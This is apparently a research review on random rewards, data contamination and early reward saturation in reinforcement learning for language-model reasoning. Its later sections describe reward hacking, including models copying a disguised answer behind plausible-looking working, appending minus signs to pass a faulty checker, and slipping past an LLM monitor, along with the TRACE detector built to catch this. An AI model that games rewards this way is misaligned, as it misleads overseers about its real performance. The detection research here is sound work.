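According to Chen and colleagues, whether random rewards help depends on how strong the model is on the problems. Their main evidence comes from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Ordinary Llama models get worse under random rewards, but this one improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a run without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply around step 150 when its updates became too large. QwQ-32B also made steady early gains when it trained on AIME problems.

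These results show that the effect extends beyond Qwen-Math, but they do not rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. QwQ-32B comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so it is not independent of the Qwen model family.

They also point to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated but did not improve in the same way. If contamination were enough to produce the gains, they argue, this model should have improved too. But Shao and colleagues found a gain on MATH-500 for the 1.5B model, after a slow first 100 steps. Smaller models also tend to memorize less from the same text, so a weaker effect is consistent with contamination.

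Chen and colleagues support their view with a simple model of what random rewards do. Suppose a group has G responses, of which n are correct. With a perfect checker, and leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages of the correct responses add up to:

n × (G − n) / G

Coin flips reward some wrong responses and fail to reward some right ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that the average loss from this total is given by the same expression, n(G − n)/G. With 16 responses, the expected loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 0.94 if 15 are. They conclude that coin flips do less damage to strong models, which helps explain why the accuracy of these models fluctuates less in training.

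But if the expected loss equals the original total, the remainder is zero, so random rewards on average give correct responses no advantage, however strong the model is. The calculation can explain why a strong model is more stable, but not why random rewards would improve it.

### What a list of sources leaves out

Chen and colleagues also believe that their training problems were new to the model. The problems come from DeepScaleR, which draws on AMC, AIME, Omni-Math and Still. None of these four names appears among the sources listed in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, which include GSM8K, MATH and NuminaMath.

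The list cannot establish this because it covers datasets that Alibaba's researchers used to build fine-tuning examples, while the base model's exposure comes mainly from its pretraining corpus. No published list gives the individual web pages, books and generated texts in that corpus.

Even a listed dataset can contain problems from a source that its name does not mention. Wu and colleagues, for example, cite NuminaMath as their source for both AMC and AIME, so a model trained on NuminaMath could have seen the same AMC and AIME problems that DeepScaleR includes. Detecting this overlap requires comparing the problems themselves rather than the dataset names.

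Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many AMC questions and some AIME 2024 questions word for word, so its pretraining data almost certainly included material from these competitions. The data may not have included the particular problems in DeepScaleR, but there is little reason to think they were missing just because a list doesn't name the competitions.

Wu and colleagues claim that the model had memorized the test. Training on new problems could still teach it to retrieve the memorized answers, so clean training problems would not refute their claim. Whether the training problems were new matters more for premature saturation in an ordinary run, where the model earns reward by answering them.

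### Tasks the model can already do

The strongest evidence that contamination is unnecessary comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a paper by a different team from the one behind RandomCalculation. They propose that random rewards work when a model is already good at a task, which they call model-task alignment. They measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If a model gives n responses to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is:

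pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct responses out of 16, the pass rate is 25%, but pass@8 is about 96%. The measure therefore identifies problems that a model can solve but often doesn't.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles. They tested the models partly on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge, and repeated the partial-prompt test on these tasks. The table shows selected results in percent. Llama's completion rates are for the base model.

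| Model and test | Questions completed from 60% | Score before training | After random rewards | After correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 21.2 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench Operation | 0.0 | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench Puzzle | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 16.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 3.8 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, KOR-Bench Operation | 0.0 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
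| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, KOR-Bench Puzzle | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 15.6 |

Under random rewards, Qwen gained 26.4 points on the Operation tasks, more than on MATH-500, although it could not complete the text of any Operation question. Llama also improved on these tasks. The models could have seen similar tasks worded differently, but recall of these particular questions is unlikely to explain the gains. Correct rewards worked better than random ones in every row of the table.

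Learning the answer format probably explains only part of Qwen's gain. Rewarding format alone raised its Operation score by 10.0 points, while random rewards raised it by 26.4. The habit of writing code also doesn't explain this model's gain well. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B writes code in 92.2% of its MATH-500 responses and is less accurate when it does, so strengthening that habit should not have raised its score on mathematics.

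Model-task alignment describes when random rewards help, but it is weaker as an explanation of why they do. Contamination would also raise pass@k, because a model that has memorized an answer will state it in at least some of its responses. A high pass@k on MATH-500 could therefore reflect memory, skill or both. *Mirage or Method?* makes a good case that random rewards can work on a skilled model without contamination, but it doesn't rule out that contamination contributed to the gains on MATH-500.

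Alignment is also an imperfect predictor. The paper reports how often each model's most common answer out of 16 is correct before training. This was 46.0% for Qwen on the Operation tasks and 46.3% for Llama on MATH-500, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26.4 points and lowered Llama's by 5.7. Pass@k may separate the two better, but something besides existing ability seems to matter. One possible factor is that the Qwen model had no chat training, so more of its ability was probably hidden.

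The same paper includes a case in which the training reward saturates early and contamination isn't needed to explain it. The researchers trained Qwen on a single logic puzzle that it had solved in 1 of 16 attempts. Within a few dozen steps, it solved that puzzle most of the time. Its accuracy also improved on new puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. The reward plateaued early and the gain was narrow because the model had only one problem to learn from.

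### Using random rewards as a control

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi write that researchers still disagree about why random rewards raise test scores. The studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models, which makes their results hard to reconcile. Yan and colleagues have looked for the cause inside the model, but they treat questions that the model learns to answer correctly during training as leaked, which assumes that contamination explains the improvement.

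Researchers can use a random-reward run as a baseline without knowing why random rewards raise scores. They train the same starting model twice with the same problems, prompt and settings, but replace the checker with a coin flip in one run. Gupta and Joshi recommend this baseline, along with a format-reward run, tests newer than the model, and more than one model family. The last recommendation matters because, of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

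If the test score rises under random rewards, a similar rise under correct rewards is not good evidence that the model learned from correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, leaving 7.7 points that clearly depended on the checker. This subtraction is approximate because the effects of the two kinds of training may overlap or interfere. A rise under random rewards also doesn't show where the ability came from. Qwen's gain on the Operation tasks would look like contamination to anyone who took every such rise as a sign of it.

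A flat score under random rewards doesn't prove that the test is clean. Wu and colleagues gave the same training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model from the same family that has already learned the chat format, and found only marginal gains. If a model can already produce its memorized answers, random rewards can do little to raise its score. Researchers therefore need to report the starting score both with and without the chat template. Random-reward runs also vary a lot between seeds, so a single flat curve could be due to chance.

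The random-reward control is more informative when run on two tests that are as similar as possible, except that one is older than the model and the other is newer. A rise on only the older test would point toward contamination, as the AIME results do. Similar rises on both would suggest that training brought out a general skill the model already had or taught it the format.

To study premature saturation, researchers could also grade the model's answers with the real checker during the random-reward run, without using the grades for training. This would show how accuracy on the training problems changes when the rewards carry no information about the answers. If accuracy rose and flattened at the same step as the reward in the ordinary run, the early plateau would not depend on correct rewards. Researchers could then compare the problems the model had been able to complete from a partial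 prompt with the rest, to see whether memorized problems caused the plateau.

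## Do models with more exposure saturate sooner?

In the most direct comparison so far, models with more exposure saturated later. Rahman and colleagues trained three small models on eight mathematics problems each, and the model with the most mathematical pretraining took more than five times as many steps to saturate as the one with the least. If contamination simply flattened reward curves, models with more exposure should saturate sooner.

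However, this result compares models, while the contamination claim predicts that within one run, the reward on memorized problems levels off before the reward on the others. No published experiment appears to have measured this, although several come close.

### Eight problems per model

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen models with instruction-tuned Llama models, which Meta pretrained on 9 trillion tokens for general use. They chose training problems from mathematics, which is common in pretraining text, from science, which is less common, and from program-generated puzzles about graphs, which are rare. The training sets ranged from 8 to 2,048 problems, and every run had 496 steps. Each step used 64 prompts with eight responses per prompt, so in the smallest runs the model answered every problem 64 times per step.

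The table shows the results with eight problems. Gains are in percentage points, from the start of training to the saturation step. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 held-out science questions that the starting models rarely solved.

| Training problems | Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
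| Mathematics | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Science | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 | – |
| Graph puzzles | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 9.1 | – |

Llama saturated first in every domain and gained the least on both tests. Two of the figures are uncertain because the paper's appendix lists different values. In the appendix, Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain on MATH-500 after mathematics training is 42.6 rather than 32.1, and Llama's gain on SCP-Hard is 2.0 rather than 3.9. Llama would still rank last with either change.

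The two Qwen models are the closest comparison because they share an architecture and differ mainly in about a trillion tokens of mathematical training text. Among the 7-billion-parameter versions, the mathematical model can complete far more MATH-500 questions from memory than the general one. If this is also true of the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, the more contaminated model saturated later.

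### Llama memorized during the run

Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's early plateau to memorization during the reinforcement learning run. By step 55, Llama had written 3,520 responses to each of its eight mathematics problems. It needed at least 512 problems to generalize meaningfully, whereas the Qwen models did about as well on mathematics tests after training on 8 problems as on 2,048.

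An experiment with wrong answer keys supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the correct answers to some of the 2,048 mathematics problems with the model's most common wrong answer to each. Llama's reward curve hardly changed, however many answers were replaced. Its pretraining text is unlikely to have paired these problems with those wrong answers, so Llama must have learned most of them during the run. Llama already gave these answers often, which made them easy to learn.

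For the Qwen models, wrong answer keys lowered the training reward, but test scores on mathematics and science held up even when 70% of the answers in the key were wrong. A model that kept giving correct answers would produce this pattern whether it had worked them out or remembered them from pretraining.

The graph puzzles show that a plateau can come early without contamination. A program generated them, so the models had almost certainly never seen these particular puzzles, yet Llama saturated by step 29. Qwen also saturated sooner on the puzzles than on mathematics or science.

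### Does the reasoning support the answer?

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which models saturate early. They found that Llama lacked faithfulness, which they define as how well the written reasoning supports the final answer. At selected steps, OpenAI's o3 model graded 16 responses to each of the eight training problems as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Llama's correct answers in mathematics came with supporting reasoning much less often than Qwen's. The researchers also considered a lack of variety, but Llama's responses to the mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's.

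Faithfulness alone does not separate the models in the other domains. In science, all of them scored high, and on the graph puzzles Llama and Qwen scored about the same. The researchers therefore measured variety among the faithful responses only, and the best generalizer scored highest on this combined measure in all three domains. With only two or three models per domain, this is weak evidence that the measure is a general predictor. Two other language models agreed reasonably well with o3's grading, but the researchers compared them only on outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

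A high faithfulness score also does not rule out recall. A judge applying these rules should mark Qwen2.5-7B's response to the recited 2^24 question as aligned, because its steps lead to the answer. A model would score low if it had memorized only final answers, but high if it had memorized worked solutions. Qwen's score could therefore reflect sound reasoning, pretraining on many worked solutions, or both.

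### Adding mathematics to Llama

To find out whether pretraining caused the difference, Rahman and colleagues trained a copy of the base Llama3.2-3B model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They then fine-tuned both versions on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, using either long reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Finally, they trained each of the four resulting models with reinforcement learning on eight problems.

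Fine-tuning on reasoning traces made reward rise for longer and raised test scores in both versions of the model. The gains were modest without the extra 52 billion tokens of mathematics and much larger with them. But when the fine-tuning data contained only final solutions, the extra mathematics did not help, and the model still failed to generalize from eight problems.

This is better evidence than the comparison between Qwen and Llama because the four models start from the same weights. It suggests that mathematical pretraining can help a model keep learning for longer if it has also learned to write out its reasoning. The long traces may also have slowed the rise in reward, because a response that hits the length limit before reaching an answer receives no reward.

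The experiment varied the amount of mathematics in the pretraining data, but not whether the data included the problems that Rahman and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. The web corpus's developers had screened it for benchmark questions, but not for those problems.

### Why contamination could still matter

The researchers' method of selecting training problems removed most of those the contamination claim is about, which are problems whose answers a model can reliably recall. For each model, they sampled 16 responses to every candidate problem and kept only the problems with 1 to 15 correct responses. A model that recalls an answer 98% of the time has a 72% chance (0.98^16) of getting all 16 right, in which case the problem is dropped.

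The sets of eight were narrower still. The sampling procedure takes one problem from each difficulty level in turn, starting with those the model solved once in 16 attempts, until it has enough. If every level contained a problem, the set had one problem the model solved once, one it solved twice, and so on up to eight times, for an average pass rate of 4.5/16, or 28%.

All the models therefore began at about the same reward, on problems they usually got wrong, so recall could not show up as a high starting reward. It could still cause an early jump, because a model that has memorized an answer but seldom puts it in the answer box may have a pass rate of 28%. Since the researchers filtered separately for each model, the models probably also trained on different problems, which may not have been equally easy to learn.

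Skill and exposure are also hard to separate, because a trillion tokens of mathematics would make a model both better at mathematics and more likely to have seen any given problem. Greater skill might delay saturation while exposure hastens it. The saturation step reflects only the net effect, so a model could saturate late even if contamination sped up part of its reward curve.

In the runs with eight problems, the model also answers every problem 64 times per step, so it can soon learn the answers, whatever it saw in pretraining. The runs with 2,048 problems would be a fairer test of pretraining recall, because the model answers each problem only about 124 times in the whole run. But the paper's tables give saturation steps only for the eight-problem runs.

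### Do the cleaner tests agree?

The claim that late saturation is associated with generalization rests partly on MATH-500, parts of which Qwen models can reproduce from memory. Gains on that test also depend little on the subject of the training problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.3 points after training on eight science problems and 32.1 after training on eight mathematics problems. Learning to format answers as required would explain this better than learning new mathematics.

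AIME 2025 would be a better check, because it is newer than these models. Rahman and colleagues list it among their tests, but their tables give results only for AIME 2024. On that test, mathematics training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score by 7.3 points, Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 1.0 and Llama's by 7.1, so the earliest model to saturate gained almost as much as the latest. Llama's gain is doubtful, because the same table shows no change in its chance of getting at least one answer right in four attempts.

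The SCP-Hard results are consistent with the claim, since the gains after mathematics training follow the order of the saturation steps. The test is small, so each question is worth two points. Its questions also come from a dataset extracted from existing university-level material, some of which may be in the models' pretraining data.

The cleanest tests in the study are newly generated graph puzzles, which no model could have memorized in pretraining, and their results are mixed. On one type, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 19.8 points and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.8. On the other, Llama gained slightly more than Qwen, 10.1 points to 8.3, despite saturating about 120 steps earlier. The link between late saturation and generalization is therefore less certain on these puzzles.

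### Training on one problem

A model whose reward saturates early can still be improving. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem for up to 2,000 steps. The problem is to find how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of the model's 128 attempts gave 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6.3% gave 12.8.

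Training accuracy on this problem levelled off before step 100, by which time the model had answered it tens of thousands of times. To earn the reward, the model had to replace a more accurate answer with the one in the answer key, so it must have learned the key's answer during the run. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks still rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a run on a geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

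The best results from training on the sail problem alone nearly matched those from training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. By step 1,860, the model's responses to the training problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working. Its responses to test questions were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500, up from 36% before training.

Most of the late improvement seems to come from an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that encourages varied responses. Without it, test scores improved little after step 150, around the time the reward saturated. The bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points. Wang and colleagues also attribute a large part of the gain from full-set training to corrected formatting. As with random rewards, much of the improvement probably came from ability the model already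 had.

The results are weaker on the newer problems in AIME 2025. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sail problem produced an average gain of 17.8 points across the six benchmarks, close to the 20.4 points from all 1,209 problems. On AIME 2025 alone, the gains were 4.1 and 7.9 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with an older reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, gained an average of 16.2 points from one problem and 17.8 from the full set, but only 2.5 and 5.0 on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 differences amount to about one question in 30, though the full set did better for both models. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points on average from the sail problem and lost half a point on AIME 2025.

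Rahman and colleagues treat saturation before step 100 as rapid and associate it with memorization. The sail problem fits the association with memorization, but the model still improved on other problems. The step numbers are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues made eight updates per step and Rahman and colleagues made one. A hundred steps in Wang and colleagues' study involve more updates than an entire run in Rahman and colleagues' study.

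### Experiments that control exposure

Researchers who build the pretraining data themselves know exactly what the model has seen. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, did this with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They pretrained a small network on data in which some digits were much more common than others, following the rule:

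p_i ∝ i^(−β)

Here p_i is the share of the i-th most common digit, and a larger β makes the data more uneven. At β = 1.2, the most common digit makes up about 41% of the images and the rarest about 2.6%. The researchers then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. The more uneven the pretraining data, the more steps the network needed to reach perfect training accuracy on the rare digits.

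In the digit experiment, less exposure meant later saturation, as the contamination claim predicts. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, where the reward rose mainly on the easy ones. But they sorted the problems by difficulty, not by whether the model had seen them. The digit experiment also doesn't involve recall, since a network can recognize a new image of a familiar digit without having memorized it.

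In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled exposure in models that write out solutions. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems that took various numbers of operations. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. That share rose on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range.

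None of the reinforcement learning problems appeared in pretraining, so the models could not have memorized their answers beforehand. A model can therefore have little left to learn because it has mastered a type of problem, even if it remembers no individual answer. To rule this out, an experiment on contamination has to compare seen and unseen problems of the same type.

### Planting test questions

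Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) ran the closest experiment to the one needed in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued the pretraining of two Qwen2.5 models and two of Google's Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens, making two versions of each model. For one version, they added five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions within the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both versions with GRPO on the GSM8K training questions, which did not include the planted ones.

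The contaminated models' advantage rose sharply when the test questions appeared in their pretraining data, but had almost disappeared by the end of pretraining. After GRPO, it returned at 2 to 4 points on GSM8K. The models had apparently retained the information, and reinforcement learning made it useful again, even though the RL training problems were different from the test questions.

Each gap is small for a test of this size. With 1,319 questions and scores near 50%, Kocyigit and Yildirim's method for calculating uncertainty gives a margin of almost 4 points either way, before allowing for differences between training runs. But the gaps all favour the contaminated models, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. The comparison would understate the effect of contamination if GSM8K was already in the original pretraining data of the supposedly clean models.

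After GRPO, the contaminated models were also slightly ahead on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning helped the models generalize from the leaked material. But GSMPlus questions are variations on the ones they planted, so the models may have benefited from familiar wording and methods.

The experiment does not test premature saturation, because reward came from questions other than the planted ones. The paper also reports no reward curves, and they would be hard to interpret because a response could earn more points for its format than the 2 it could earn for a correct answer.

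### What a direct test would look like

To test this directly, researchers could add some of the reinforcement learning problems to the pretraining data and withhold the rest. They should start with a model whose training data is public, so they can check that none of the problems are already there. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) uses Pythia partly for this reason. It also splits the GSM8K test set into 660 leaked questions and 659 unleaked ones, although it leaks the 660 through fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

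Researchers would write or generate new problems of one type and assign them at random to the groups in the table. The last column gives the result expected if recall causes early saturation.

| Group | Text planted in pretraining | Expected reward curve |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | None | Rises only as the model learns to solve the problems |
| Question only | The question | Close to the withheld group |
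| Question and answer | The question with its final answer | Starts high or jumps early, then flattens |
| Worked solution | The question with all its steps | Also flattens early, perhaps less reliably because longer texts are harder to recall |

A second model would be trained on data with the planted and withheld problems swapped. Each problem would then serve as its own control, so an unusually easy batch of planted problems could not produce the result.

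The number of copies also matters, since five copies had almost no visible effect by the end of Kocyigit and Yildirim's pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a pretraining experiment that inserted benchmark questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and held back 10,000 others for comparison. The model forgot much of the material as training continued. At 144 copies, the effect was still statistically significant after the model had trained on five times the text usually considered optimal for its size. Testing a similar range of copies would show how much exposure it takes to change a reward curve.

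During reinforcement learning, the planted and withheld problems would appear in the same batches, and only correct answers would earn a reward. Researchers should not filter the problems by pass rate, because that would remove the best-remembered ones. They should also record the reward the first time each problem appears, before the model can learn the answer during the run. With 1,000 problems in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be at most about 2.2 points, so a gap of 5 points or more would be fairly easy to detect.

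A gap between the groups would show that recall raises the reward. To show that recall makes a whole run saturate early, researchers would also have to vary the share of planted problems, for example from none to 20% and 60%, while keeping everything else the same. If the claim is right, runs with a larger share would plateau sooner and gain less on new problems of the same type. If every run plateaued at the same step, contamination would be raising the reward without changing when it flattens.

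## How can recall be told apart from reasoning, easy problems and reward hacking?

A recalled answer is correct, so a second, better grader will also accept it. Most reward hacks fail that check, so they are the easiest cause of early high reward to rule out. The main evidence for separating recall from reasoning on easy problems is whether the model can recite the training problems and whether it does equally well on fresh ones. Tests that cut the model's reasoning short or examine its internals can provide further evidence, but their results are easy to misread.

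### Grading the answers again

Gupta and Joshi recommend running a trusted grader alongside the reward grader. If the model is exploiting the reward grader, their scores diverge. In one run they describe, the reward from a fine-tuned language-model checker diverged from true accuracy near step 450. Hacking can also produce a plateau. When a checker for arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", true accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

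Some checker faults look much like contamination. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one case, weak unit tests for code raised training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. Stricter tests would reject the faulty programs but still pass a correct program recalled from pretraining.

Regrading misses hacks that end in the correct answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a hack by putting the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy the ID while writing what looked like ordinary working, so grading their final answers could not expose the hack. To detect it, the researchers swapped in a wrong ID and checked whether the model still got the problem right. Pretraining contamination is a similar leak, but the answer is in the model's weights, where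 researchers can't simply replace it.

In the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps when the prompt gave the answer directly. When the model had to compute the answer from a hint, such as 3×3+3 for 12, the reward rose more slowly, and more operations slowed it further. Every version ended near a reward of 1. Recalled answers might have a similar effect, with the reward saturating earlier when the model can retrieve them more easily. The comparison is loose, though, because every problem came with a hint, whereas a model remembers only parts of its pretraining corpus.

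### What to expect from each cause

The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause if it alone produced the early rise in reward. The partial-prompt test is the one described earlier, run without a chat template on the base model before reinforcement learning.

| Cause | Pass rate at step 0 | Partial-prompt test on training problems | Regraded accuracy | Accuracy on fresh problems | Written steps support the answer? |
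|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | High, unless the prompt format hides it | Completes many questions, often with the answer | Matches the reward | Well below training accuracy | Not always, but yes if the model memorized whole solutions |
| In-run memorization | Usually low | Completes few | Matches the reward if the answer key is right | Little gain | Often not |
| Easy problems | High | Completes few | Matches the reward | High from the start | Yes |
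| Format learning | Low with the template, higher without | Completes few | Starts above the reward if the grader accepts unboxed answers | Rises with the reward | Yes |
| Reward hacking | Usually low | Completes few | Well below the reward | Little gain, or a fall | Usually not |

Recall of whole solutions and skill on easy problems look the same in three of the five columns: both start high, survive regrading, and come with sensible working. Only the partial-prompt test and the fresh problems separate them. The fresh problems have to be as hard as the originals, or a drop in accuracy won't be evidence of recall. In the partial-prompt test, completing a question doesn't establish that the model recalls its answer.

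Format learning can occur together with recall, when the template hides memorized answers until the model learns where to put them. The jump in reward, the pass rate on the question without the template, and regrading all fail to show whether the model had memorized the answers or could already work them out.

In-run memorization can also resemble this hidden recall, since both begin with a low pass rate and end with a high reward that doesn't carry over to fresh problems. The reward on a problem's first appearance, together with the pass rate on the bare question, should separate the two. A late jump in reward is another clue that the model memorized the problem during the run. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, saw what looks like an example when the reward on some hard-to-learn problems rose sharply in prolonged runs while validation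 performance fell.

Real runs mix these causes, so the tests work better on individual problems than on the average reward. A set could contain easy problems, recalled ones and a few with a faulty answer key, and the average would not distinguish between them.

### Cutting the reasoning short

If a model already has the answer, it shouldn't need written working to produce that answer. Researchers can test this by stopping the working partway and making the model answer at once. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used this method to look for post-hoc reasoning, which is steps written after the model has settled on an answer. It cut the working after each sentence and recorded whether the model gave the same answer as with the full working.

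Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a detector for reward hacking called TRACE. They cut each response at several points, force an answer, and measure how often that answer earns the reward. On mathematics they draw five answers at each cut. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

TRACE = ∫₀¹ R(f) df

R(f) is the expected reward when the model answers after a fraction f of its reasoning. A response scores 1 if it could earn the reward before any reasoning and at every later cutoff, and about 0.1 if it could earn the reward only in the last tenth of the reasoning.

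The researchers tested TRACE on models they had trained to exploit known loopholes. Besides the disguised answer, the loopholes included a maths checker that accepted any negative number. Some models worked through the problem normally and added a minus sign at the end, so their working showed almost no sign of cheating. A separate 72-billion-parameter language model that checked the responses for cheating did poorly on these.

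The results are F1 scores, which equal 1 when a detector catches every hack and raises no false alarms. On a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model trained with the disguised answers, TRACE came close to 1, while the language-model reader levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the reader scored below 0.1. Response length did not help detect hacking, because it changed in much the same way in hacking and honest models.

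TRACE flags a response when its score is above the starting model's average. This works for hacks learned during training, but pretraining contamination is already in the starting model. If that model can already state half the answers without reasoning, the threshold will be high and recalled answers will look normal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for models that hack before training, and suggest setting the threshold on problems known to be free of loopholes. To detect contamination, the threshold would have to be set on fresh problems.

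### Why an early answer is ambiguous

An early correct answer may come from recall, reward hacking or an easy problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. They also forced the model to answer early and had another model judge whether the written reasoning had reached a conclusion yet.

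On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice well from the beginning of its reasoning, long before it could be predicted from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. One of the questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe predicted the answer with high confidence throughout.

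Knowledge tests are meant to measure recall, such as remembering what a term means. Neither the probe nor a forced answer shows whether the model learned the fact from a history book or from a copy of the test.

Larger models also settle on an answer earlier. Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and smaller related models, and found that the probes predicted the answer at the start of reasoning most accurately in the largest model and at near chance in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. A rise in early answers over a training run could therefore mean that the model is getting better at the problems.

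What counts as early also depends on the task. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) measured the fraction of its reasoning a model needs before its answer stops changing. The most common fraction was close to zero for a set of trivia questions, around 0.8 for GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 for AIME 2024. An answer that settles in the first tenth of the reasoning would therefore be unusual on MATH-500 but expected on trivia.

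Verbose responses also make these causes harder to tell apart. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of the reasoning and found that models retained most of their accuracy even after large cuts, and that some wrong answers became right. A model that solves a problem in the first fifth of a response and spends the rest checking it will get a high TRACE score without recalling the answer or exploiting the reward. Cutting at a fixed number of tokens, as well as at a percentage, would help identify these cases.

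The forced answer also has to be short, or the test can count ordinary reasoning as an instant answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some models continue reasoning in the answer section when their reasoning is stopped very early. This was common on MATH-500, where many answers are expressions that take a few lines to work out. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B described how to multiply polynomials in its reasoning, then did the multiplication in the answer section.

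### Answering with no reasoning at all

The strictest version of the test removes the reasoning completely. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correct answers, then examined by hand the responses that reached the correct answer. They sorted those with flawed reasoning into six types. One type is the "miracle step", in which the working wanders or fails and the correct result then appears with no derivation. In one response, the model tries two pairs of functions, rejects both, and then happens to try the right pair.

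To find out where these results come from, they had the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for those with other types of flawed solution.

Mang and colleagues consider several explanations and conclude that memorization probably contributed. Even with reasoning, this model solves under 20% of the competition-level problems on a first attempt, so easy problems are unlikely to explain most of the result. Blind guessing doesn't explain it either. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

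Educated guessing is harder to rule out. For the AIME 2024 problem whose answer is 540, the candidates include 480, 600, 840, 900, 960, 1,080 and 1,200. These are all multiples of 60, as is 540, and the last two are too large to be AIME answers. A model that firmly remembered 540 should put it first and give little weight to the others. The list looks more like the output of a model that can roughly tell which numbers the problem could produce. Mang and colleagues say that the candidates reflect knowledge of the problem, but a model could have such knowledge without knowing the answer.

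A correct answer that only ranks somewhere among the model's 64 candidates would earn little reward, because RLVR samples from the model's probabilities and an answer ranked fortieth will hardly ever appear. For early saturation, it is more useful to compare how often the model answers correctly in a single attempt, without reasoning, on training problems and on fresh problems of the same difficulty.

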